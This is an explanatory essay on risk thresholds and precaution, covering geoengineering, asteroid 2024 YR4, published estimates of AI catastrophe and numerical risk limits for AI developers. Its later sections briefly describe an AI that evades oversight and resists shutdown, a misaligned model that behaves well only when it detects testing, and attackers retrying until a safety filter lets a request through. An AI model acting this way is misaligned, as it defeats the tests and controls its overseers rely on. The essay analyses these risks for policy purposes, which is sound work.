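This example applies the three limits to solar geoengineering, using invented estimates. The probability floor is one in a million, and the severity-scaled limit excludes any danger with fewer than 0.01 expected deaths.

| Feared harm | Estimated chance | Probability floor | Plausibility test | Severity-scaled limit |
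| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The monsoon fails and 100 million people starve | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 | Unclear | Take precautions | Take precautions |
| A spraying aircraft crashes and kills 100 people | 1 in 10 million | Ignore | Take precautions | Ignore |
| An unknown reaction kills all 8 billion people | A guess of 1 in a billion | Ignore | Ignore | Take precautions |

No two of the limits give the same result for all three harms. The floor doesn't settle the monsoon case, because the scientists' range extends both above and below it. The plausibility test can't exclude the aircraft crash, because the ways aircraft crash are well known. Under the severity-scaled limit, a guess is enough to make the unknown reaction count, which leaves the limit open to Pascal's Mugging.

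Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, combines two of them. A danger must first pass a plausibility test. If it does, the worse the outcome would be, the less evidence is needed for precaution. Fears that 5G phone networks damage people's health fail the plausibility test, so it doesn't matter how severe the damage would be. Where the probabilities are well known, Hopster would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead of the precautionary principle. This gives sensible results for all three harms in the table. The government would take precautions for the monsoon, weigh the crash against the benefits and ignore the unknown reaction.

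However, a plausibility test excludes dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Boyer-Kassem cites researchers who think precaution matters most in these cases, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, did to the ozone layer. Before chemists worked out how CFCs could do this, the danger would have failed the test. But a principle strict enough to have stopped CFCs at that stage would also have stopped thousands of harmless chemicals.

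The plausibility test differs from a probability floor because plausibility depends on the quality of the evidence. The aircraft crash, for example, is very improbable but perfectly plausible. The distinction holds even though, as Hopster accepts, anyone with enough evidence to call an outcome realistic could also give it a rough probability. Hopster's signs of good evidence include a well-understood mechanism, independent lines of support, agreement among experts and historical precedents.

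### When nobody knows the probability

People usually invoke the precautionary principle when they don't know the probabilities, so a probability threshold may be unusable in the cases it is meant for. Carter and Peterson answer that experts can give their own best estimate without measured frequencies, and need only establish that it is below the threshold.

Carter and Peterson also see that an estimated probability is not enough, since the experts may have little confidence in it. Suppose they put the chance that a chemical causes cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1% chance that this figure is correct. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100 billion, so the chemical would seem safer the less confident the experts were. Carter and Peterson consider setting separate limits instead, such as a probability below one in a million and confidence of at least 95%. A regulator could then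 ignore a risk of 1 in 1.1 million held with 95% confidence, but not a risk of one in a trillion held with 94.9% confidence. They think this is also wrong, because the second risk is so much smaller.

Both problems look less serious with Ord and colleagues' formula, which adds the chance of harm if the estimate is wrong. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the total for the first chemical is about 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 100 billion. The other two risks come to about 6 in a million and 5 in a million, so the one that seemed a million times smaller is only slightly smaller. But someone still has to estimate the 1 in 10,000, and with a new technology there may be nothing to base it on.

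Hopster would settle on the worst realistic outcome before judging the evidence for it. If climate models suggest the North Sea will rise by at most 1 metre this century, doubts about the models might be a reason to plan for 2 metres. Once planners have settled on 2 metres as the worst realistic case, weaker evidence for it is a reason to take less precaution. Similarly, if realistic estimates of a catastrophe's probability range from 0.001% to 10%, Hopster would use 10%. On this approach, the government in the example would treat the monsoon's failure as a 1 in 100 risk, far above the floor.

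This makes the floor usable, but the result depends heavily on who decides which estimates are realistic. Adding one expert with an alarming model could raise the highest estimate a thousandfold. The plausibility test must therefore apply to the estimates as well as to the disaster.

If the required evidence depends on how severe a harm is, it matters who judges the severity. In Carter and Peterson's example, a salmon species might die out in Alaska. An environmental regulator would call this severe and ask for little evidence before restricting a project, while a construction company would ask for much more. In 2012, work on a $15 million highway project in Texas stopped for several weeks because of a spider that people had believed extinct. If one person's alarm were enough, almost any harm would count as severe. Carter and Peterson argue that averaging everyone's views doesn't work well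 either, because developers and regulators each tend to take the same position whatever the real damage would be. The question is easier when many people would die, since hardly anyone would dispute that this is severe.

### When to act on an asteroid

Astronomers and space agencies have a working scheme with explicit limits. Two international groups run it on the recommendation of the United Nations. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks asteroids and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) considers how to deflect them. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out the limits, which the group agreed in 2017:

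| Response | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| Start preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Start planning space missions | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

A 1% limit would be very lax for a chemical or a reactor. SMPAG describes it as a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and warning them too late. It is tolerable for asteroids because astronomers start work long before the probability of an impact reaches 1%. The European Space Agency lists every known object with any chance of hitting the Earth, and the list has 2,221 entries according to ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). According to *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025), one in a million is usually the probability at which an object becomes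 a concern for impact warning systems.

The size limits partly reflect severity. SMPAG set the limit for ground preparations at 20 metres because an asteroid about 18 metres across did surprising damage when it exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gives the estimated chance of impact as 1.2% on 27 January 2025. Two days later, when the estimate was 1.3%, the network issued a warning. This was the first asteroid observed to meet the criteria for a warning, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*.

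The mission planners (SMPAG) met on 31 January and decided it was too early to act. The asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres across, so it may not have met their 50-metre limit. On 5 February, when the chance of impact was 1.6%, they still thought it was too early to recommend specific missions.

The chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, fell below 1% by 21 February and reached 0.004% on 23 February. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, credit the fall to observations with some of the world's largest telescopes, after a full moon had interrupted tracking for about a week.

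The estimated chance of impact rose during those weeks because of new observations, not because the asteroid changed course. Each observation narrowed the range of places where the asteroid could be in 2032, and as long as the Earth was still within that range, the Earth took up a larger share of it. Suppose, as a simplification, that an asteroid is equally likely to cross anywhere along a line 1 million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1.3% of the line. If astronomers narrow the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to 3.1%. If they narrow it again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. Astronomers would therefore often see a rise to 3% before a false alarm ends.

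There was still a chance of about 4% that the asteroid would hit the Moon and throw debris towards satellites. IAWN (2026) concluded that such impacts do not require formal alerts, although a threat to people might justify a higher level of notification. In February 2026 astronomers found the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that these observations cut the uncertainty about its path more than thirtyfold and ruled out a collision with the Moon in 2032 and with the Earth for the next 100 years. Farnocchia (2026) found in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that the asteroid was about 61 metres across, so it had been large enough for mission planning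 after all.

### A limit for each response

The asteroid scheme suggests that cheap responses can start at a much lower probability than expensive ones, so a danger doesn't need a single limit below which everyone ignores it.

Suppose an asteroid impact would cause $10 billion of damage and a $500 million mission would certainly prevent it. Launching the mission at once is worth the cost only if the chance of impact is above 1 in 20. But suppose a $5 million design study now would let space agencies wait and launch only if astronomers later confirm that the asteroid will hit. The study would then save $9.5 billion if the asteroid is going to hit, so it is worth paying for at any chance above about 1 in 1,900. With a 3.1% chance of impact, the agencies should pay for the study but not launch the mission yet.

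The order of precautions depends on timing as well as cost. In SMPAG's scheme, planning a space mission starts at a 1% chance of impact, and preparing on the ground starts only at 10%. Missions can take decades to prepare, while emergency planners can do little until astronomers know roughly where the asteroid would land.

Setting a separate limit for each response also fits Steel's rule of proportionality, which Hopster includes in the precautionary principle. Under this rule, a precaution should be stronger when the threat is more plausible or more severe. In the geoengineering example, a government might pay for research on the monsoon even if the probability of harm were far too low to justify a ban.

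Asteroids are an unusually easy case because a few more weeks of observation usually show whether one will hit, and waiting does little harm when the impact would be years away. Hopster points out more research helps when findings are preliminary, but may not help soon when the system is hard to predict. Small trials of geoengineering might never show what a full programme would do to the monsoon. The government might then have to decide whether to go ahead while the estimates still ranged from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100.

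## How do estimates of AI catastrophe compare with these thresholds?

Published estimates of the chance of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) range from below 0.01% to 99.99%, and nearly all of them are far above the levels at which regulators ignore a risk. These figures are people's judgements. Astronomers could measure the orbit of asteroid 2024 YR4 to calculate its chance of hitting the Earth, but nobody has a comparable method for AI catastrophes.

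According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), experts mostly worry about two kinds of catastrophe. Someone could use AI to develop biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure, or people could lose control of an AI system that evades oversight and resists shutdown.

### Who has estimated what

The newest panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains an assistant to human workers, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

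On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the average estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026. About 3 percentage points of that came from AI, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

Some people who build AI give higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high".

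Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, is probably the best-known sceptic. He thinks any figure is a wild guess, but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists his estimate as below 0.01%.

In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a good forecasting record, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the medians as 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The following year, 22 people who disagreed about AI took part in a joint project. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the concerned group put it at 20%.

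The third estimate comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, both with no time limit and for the next 100 years.

The results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5%, while researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the experts least concerned about catastrophe also knew least about the basic ideas of AI safety. They may be less concerned because they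 haven't come across the arguments, or they may seldom read about the danger because they already doubt it.

### The figures as annual risks

The formula for turning a lifetime cancer risk into an annual one works here too. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, so the annual risk is

1 − (1 − 0.0038)^(1/78) ≈ 4.9 × 10^−5,

or about 5 in 100,000. Extinction would kill everyone, so this is also each person's individual risk. It is about 50 times the one in a million per year that British regulators call broadly acceptable.

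The 2026 panel considered a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so each person's risk is at least a tenth of the probability. Here are the estimates beside some of the regulatory limits, from lowest to highest:

| Limit or estimate | As stated | Annual risk to one person, in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US cancer standard** | 1 in a million per lifetime | 0.014 |
| **Britain, broadly acceptable** | 1 in a million per year | 1 |
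| LeCun | Below 0.01%, assumed to mean by 2100 | Below 1.3 |
| **US reactors, cancer deaths** | 1 in 500,000 per year | 2 |
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% by 2100 | 16 |
| **OSHA, significant risk** | 1 in 1,000 per working life | 22 |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 2% by 2100 | At least 27 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 49 |
| **Britain, unacceptable for the public** | 1 in 10,000 per year | 100 |
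| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | At least 140 |
| Experts, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 390 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | 3% by 2100 | 410 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% in 100 years | 510 |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% by 2100 | 2,900 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% in 10 years | Over 10,000 |

The conversion spreads each risk evenly over the years, although forecasters may expect most of it to fall in particular decades. Except for the 2026 panel's estimate, it also treats every catastrophe as killing everyone. That overstates the risk of death in the 2023 figures, because people could permanently lose control of their future and survive.

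To meet the British standard, the chance of extinction over 78 years would have to be below about 1 in 13,000, which is a fiftieth of the superforecasters' median and a fifteenth of the sceptics'. The American cancer standard is much stricter and would require a chance of about 1 in 900,000, which is 3,400 times lower than the superforecasters' median and 1,100 times lower than the sceptics'. Of the people in the table, only LeCun might put the risk low enough to count as de minimis by either standard.

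These limits on individual risk also don't account for everyone dying at once. The superforecasters' estimate is equivalent to about 6 in a billion per hour, which is several times what aviation rules allow for a single failure condition that would destroy one airliner.

### Opinions without a track record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. But AI has never caused an extinction, and nobody has a theory for calculating the odds. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance at 10 to 20%, likewise told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

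Accurate forecasts on other subjects are only weak evidence that a forecaster's estimate of AI catastrophe is reliable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a group in which three-quarters gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate, but predicting next year's test scores is very different from predicting whether humanity will survive the century.

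Even a long record of forecasting disasters might not be enough to judge whether a forecaster's estimates are accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none happens. That would occur about 61% of the time if the forecaster was right, and almost always if the true chances were one in a million, so the record would be only weak evidence of which is correct.

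The wording of the question can also greatly affect the estimate. When researchers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. That is less than one in a billion per year, well below every limit in the table.

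AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the 2023 survey, argues that AI researchers probably didn't make this kind of mistake. Someone who meant 0.0001% would probably have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it's hard to believe they all meant something tiny. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those from researchers who had not. These are good reasons to think the respondents meant roughly what they wrote, but they don't show that the estimates were right.

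In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for probabilities at all, because the answers hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. In mid-2024 they asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% of the roughly 3,700 who answered named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. This is useful evidence about priorities, but it doesn't show that the others considered the risk negligible. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about criminals using AI today.

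Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is a strong reason not to treat 0.38% and 3% as measurements, but a weaker reason to ignore the risk, because someone who calls it de minimis is also making an estimate, and a much more confident one. Suppose a person thinks the superforecasters are probably wrong and the true risk is zero. They would have to be about 98% sure the risk is zero to put the annual risk below one in a million, and 99.97% sure to meet the American cancer standard.

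They could reply that the superforecasters' estimate deserves no weight, since it is no better supported than an estimate of one in a billion. That would be reasonable if nobody could describe how a disaster might happen, as with the pencil that might destroy the world. But researchers have described several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and many people who know the technology well find them believable.

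### Limits designed for other hazards

Regulators designed their limits for a single chemical, aircraft or reactor, but an estimate of AI catastrophe covers a whole industry worldwide, so road traffic may be a fairer comparison. Crashes kill about 107 in every million Americans a year, roughly twice the superforecasters' figure for AI, and people accept this risk in order to drive.

Governments do not treat traffic deaths as de minimis. They test drivers, inspect cars and redesign dangerous junctions, and a risk half as large would presumably deserve attention too. Car crashes also kill only a few people at a time, and everyone else can learn from them.

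Regulators usually had better evidence about the hazards they set limits for than there is about AI catastrophe. They still had to estimate the smallest risks, but they could do so from animal tests and equipment failure rates, using models that other experts could check. An AI developer could not show that it met a one-in-a-million limit by citing a survey of opinions.

Some standards are also much more lenient. Many risk-governance frameworks classify a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The 2026 panel's median estimate for rapid progress was only 1% by 2030. But "intolerable" marks the point where action becomes compulsory, like a *de manifestis* risk, and a risk well below that point can still be too large to ignore.

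### The benefits of AI

AI might also save lives. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if AI prevented 1% of those deaths, it would save 600,000 people a year, more than the 390,000 expected deaths a year that the superforecasters' figure implies. Someone who counted only the people alive today could then reasonably accept the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* analyzes a similar tradeoff, how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth.

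This reasoning doesn't work for the highest estimates. If Hubinger is right, AI has at least a 10% chance of killing eight billion people within ten years. That averages out to at least 80 million expected deaths a year, more than now occur from all causes.

AI's benefits may be a reason to accept the risk, but the decision should still take that risk into account. The benefits are also a weak argument against modest precautions. Suppose a safety measure would delay those benefits by a month, leading to 50,000 deaths, but would cut the risk, which superforecasters put at 0.38%, by a tenth. The measure would save about 3 million lives in expectation.

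Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raise a different concern, that speculation about the future distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This could be a good reason to spend more on those problems, but it doesn't change how likely a catastrophe is.

### A long future or a short one

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised many estimates of existential risk as inflated. He also argues that high estimates can weaken the case for giving overwhelming priority to preventing extinction. That case usually depends on humanity having a very long future, but if extinction is likely this century and just as likely in every later one, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this century.

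Suppose the chance of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, the expected value rises by only f × v, whatever r is. Removing a tenth of this century's risk therefore adds a tenth of the value of one century, even if humanity could survive for millions of years.

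The argument is much weaker if the danger is temporary, for example because people will eventually learn to control advanced AI, and nobody knows whether they will. But the risk is too large to be de minimis even if we count only people now alive, because a 0.38% chance of killing all of them means about 30 million expected deaths.

### The chance of making a difference

Few of the estimates above are small enough to justify the comparison with Pascal's Mugging, though the chance that any one person's effort will prevent the catastrophe may well be that small.

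Kosonen gives a deliberately cautious estimate of what a large effort could achieve. Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next 100 years, about a quarter of the superforecasters' figure, and spending $1 billion on safety would remove 1% of that risk. The chance of extinction would fall by

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that is 80,000 lives saved in expectation, at $12,500 each. Malaria nets are cheaper, since $10,000 spent on them saves about 2.5 lives, or one life for every $4,000. AI safety becomes the better buy if extinction would cost more than 25 billion lives, counting people not yet born. All this depends on the 1%, which is a guess. If the true figure were 100 times lower, each life would cost $1.25 million.

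Kosonen argues that, under the main versions of discounting, ignoring small probabilities does not excuse a person from helping. Under naive discounting, the result depends on how the person describes extinction, as it did with asbestos. A 0.1% chance over a century is about a 1 in 100,000 chance each year. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the person must consider extinction this century but may ignore extinction in any single year, such as 2041.

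Tail discounting, which trims the best and worst outcomes, avoids this problem. Kosonen points out that some futures could be worse than extinction, such as one in which suffering outweighs everything good. If a future like that has a 1 in 1,000 chance and the threshold is 1 in 10,000, the trimming removes only part of that chance and leaves extinction untouched.

The excuse for ignoring a remote risk is strongest if the threshold applies to the difference one person makes. On Kosonen's figures, a donor who gives $10,000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction, which is above Monton's threshold but far below one in a million. Kosonen replies that people should consider what they can achieve together, as with the ten million rockets that could stop an asteroid. This makes sense for a shared duty, but it is harder to justify to a donor who cares only about the results of their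 own gift and can't influence anyone else's. A government that can spend the whole $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction by itself, which is ten times higher than a threshold of one in a million.

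## Could AI developers be held to a numerical risk limit?

Aviation rules limit how often a failure may destroy an airliner. AI companies have mostly limited what a system may be able to do before they add safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call the first kind of limit a risk threshold and the second a capability threshold. A risk threshold combines a probability with a severity, such as no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold might be the ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon.

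Capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared. But evaluators can test what a model can do, while nobody can yet estimate its risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold, then relying mainly on capability tests when deciding whether to release a model.

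### From a risk limit to a safeguard

Here is how this could work for biological weapons, with invented figures:

1. A regulator decides that releasing a model may add at most 1 in 100,000 per year to the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people.
2. Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year seriously attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The chance of an attack is then about 1 in 5,000 per year.
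3. A model that doubled each group's chance would add another 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times the limit. Without safeguards, a model could raise each group's chance by no more than 5%. That is the capability threshold.
4. The company could still release the stronger model if its safeguards stopped at least 95% of the groups from getting this help.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If 200 groups tried each year instead of 20, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of them.

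The limit in the first step is also hard to agree on. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For transporting dangerous substances, British regulators treated 1 in 10,000 per year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss figures for fixed installations and tunnels were 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. Under the strictest of these limits, the company in the example could let only about 1 in 20 million groups past its safeguards.

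Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should justify each expected death, using airlines' revenue to measure the benefit. Measuring the benefit would be harder for AI because company revenue leaves out benefits such as scientific discoveries.

### Risk compared with what?

The limit in the example applies to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The size of that risk depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models.

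Suppose companies release 20 models in turn, and each adds exactly the permitted 1 in 100,000 to the existing yearly chance of an attack. Every release is within the limit, but together they double that chance to 1 in 2,500. The thousand towns that each approved a chemical had the same problem. A company could even argue that its model adds no risk because a rival's model already offers the same help.

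A fixed starting point, such as the world before capable AI, would prevent this. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, expect reliable data on attacks planned without AI to become scarce, which would make that starting point harder to use. A regulator could also set one limit for all models together. American rocket regulators did something similar when they replaced separate launch limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

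### What company frameworks contain

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company stated what probability of a given harm it would accept. Here are three of their definitions beside the aviation limit:

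| | Severity | Permitted probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No number |
| xAI (misuse only) | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | No number |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined | "Heightened risk" |
| US aviation | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |

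Most of the capability thresholds were vague too. Companies referred to "meaningful uplift", for example, without explaining how much help was meaningful. OpenAI was more precise about AI that speeds up AI research. One of its thresholds was progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. But no company set a measurable target, like the 95% in the bioweapon example, for its safeguards against misuse.

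The scores measure published commitments, not what companies do in practice. The reviewers also work for SaferAI, a group that helped write one of the twelve frameworks. Neither point affects the finding that the frameworks lack probabilities, which anyone can check by reading them.

### "Low" and "very low"

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that puts less weight on capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, part of an online summary of one of its model evaluations. Anthropic expresses its main conclusions in words, calling the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model "very low but not negligible". It also rated the risk from the more capable Claude Mythos Preview "very low", although it had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security.

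In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected a document that had described a later model's alignment risk as "low" in one place and "very low" in another. The correct rating was "very low". By August Anthropic had raised it to "low", explaining that it had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Readers can tell that the company thinks the risk has risen, but not whether it has doubled or increased fiftyfold.

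Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses similar words for the steps of its argument. It claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It also claims that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%. If misalignment of this kind would otherwise cause a catastrophe, the remaining risk is 2%. Another reader might choose 0.1% and 80%, which leaves 0.02%. The first figure is 100 times the second, and even the second is 200 times one in a million.

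Outsiders can still challenge a verbal rating. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for the catastrophic risk from models automating research. But a reviewer can't check whether a risk is below the company's limit if the company has never stated one.

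### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin for problems such as tests that miss some of what a model can do.

AI developers may choose whether to express risk in numbers. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the code accepts a rating such as "moderate", or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", as well as percentages and sums in euros. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what qualifies.

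California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and assess catastrophic risks. Jackson and colleagues describe these as risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's, but it too lacks a numerical probability. New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Provisions of both laws apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Lawfare, a legal publication.

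California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. If a company promised to keep a risk below 1 in 100,000, a regulator could use the company's own estimates against it, but it would be much harder to prove that a risk was not "acceptable". A law requiring every company to state a number would remove this incentive.

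Federal proposals have focused on severity and procedure. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers test for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, show how they had reduced them, publish the results and answer to a government agency. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

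Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put mandatory risk assessments first among five principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". Congress would still have to decide how small the risks must be. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Democrats take control of Congress in January and could pass a bill, but Stanton expects a cool response from the White House (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

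### The case for a number

A company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it states how much. If it gave a figure, others could compare that figure with the risks they accept from reactors or aircraft, and object. The company could also measure the dangers of bioweapons and cyberattacks in the same units and spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk a model poses is acceptable once the model is ready to sell.

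Building a risk model can help even before anyone fills in the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that the model shows which steps in an attack are bottlenecks, and so where a safeguard might do the most good.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very advanced AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton's supposed limit of three in a million for igniting the atmosphere. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is about 1,300 times that limit.

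Compton's figure is an awkward model for AI because no known calculation produced it. The bomb's physicists could work out a safety margin from the laws of physics, but AI researchers have no comparable laws that would give them a margin, let alone a probability. For now, a Compton constant would depend heavily on expert judgement, but a company that published one would have to defend its reasoning.

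### The case against

Engineers can count how often pumps fail, but AI companies have few past disasters to learn from. Jackson and colleagues describe three sources of evidence, all with serious weaknesses. Capability tests show what a model can do, but not how likely anyone is to cause harm with it. Incident records are patchy and seldom show what part AI played. Expert judgement is slow to collect and prone to bias, and experts need the other two sources to calibrate their estimates.

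Unlike a pump, an attacker also looks for ways around the safety system. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts to get dangerous instructions. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 500 times has a 99.3% chance of getting through at least once. A limit on the chance that safeguards fail would therefore have to apply to each attacker rather than each attempt. Tests could also understate the risk of losing control of a model, because a misaligned model might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

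A risk estimate can also look far more exact than it is. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies will produce conveniently low estimates, and suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon. If there are five stages and each assessor gives a 1 in 10 chance of success, multiplying those chances gives 1 in 100,000.

But the groups might differ widely around the average of 1 in 10. If a tenth of them are skilled and have a 91% chance at every stage, and the rest have a 1% chance, the average at each stage is still 1 in 10. The chance that a randomly chosen group completes all five is then about 6%, over 6,000 times the first answer. Assessors could avoid this mistake by estimating the chance of success at each stage for a group that has completed the earlier ones, as reactor analysts do. Jackson and colleagues report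 that most current AI risk models assume independence.

Safeguards can also fail simply because they are switched off, which testing how well they work would not reveal. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors.

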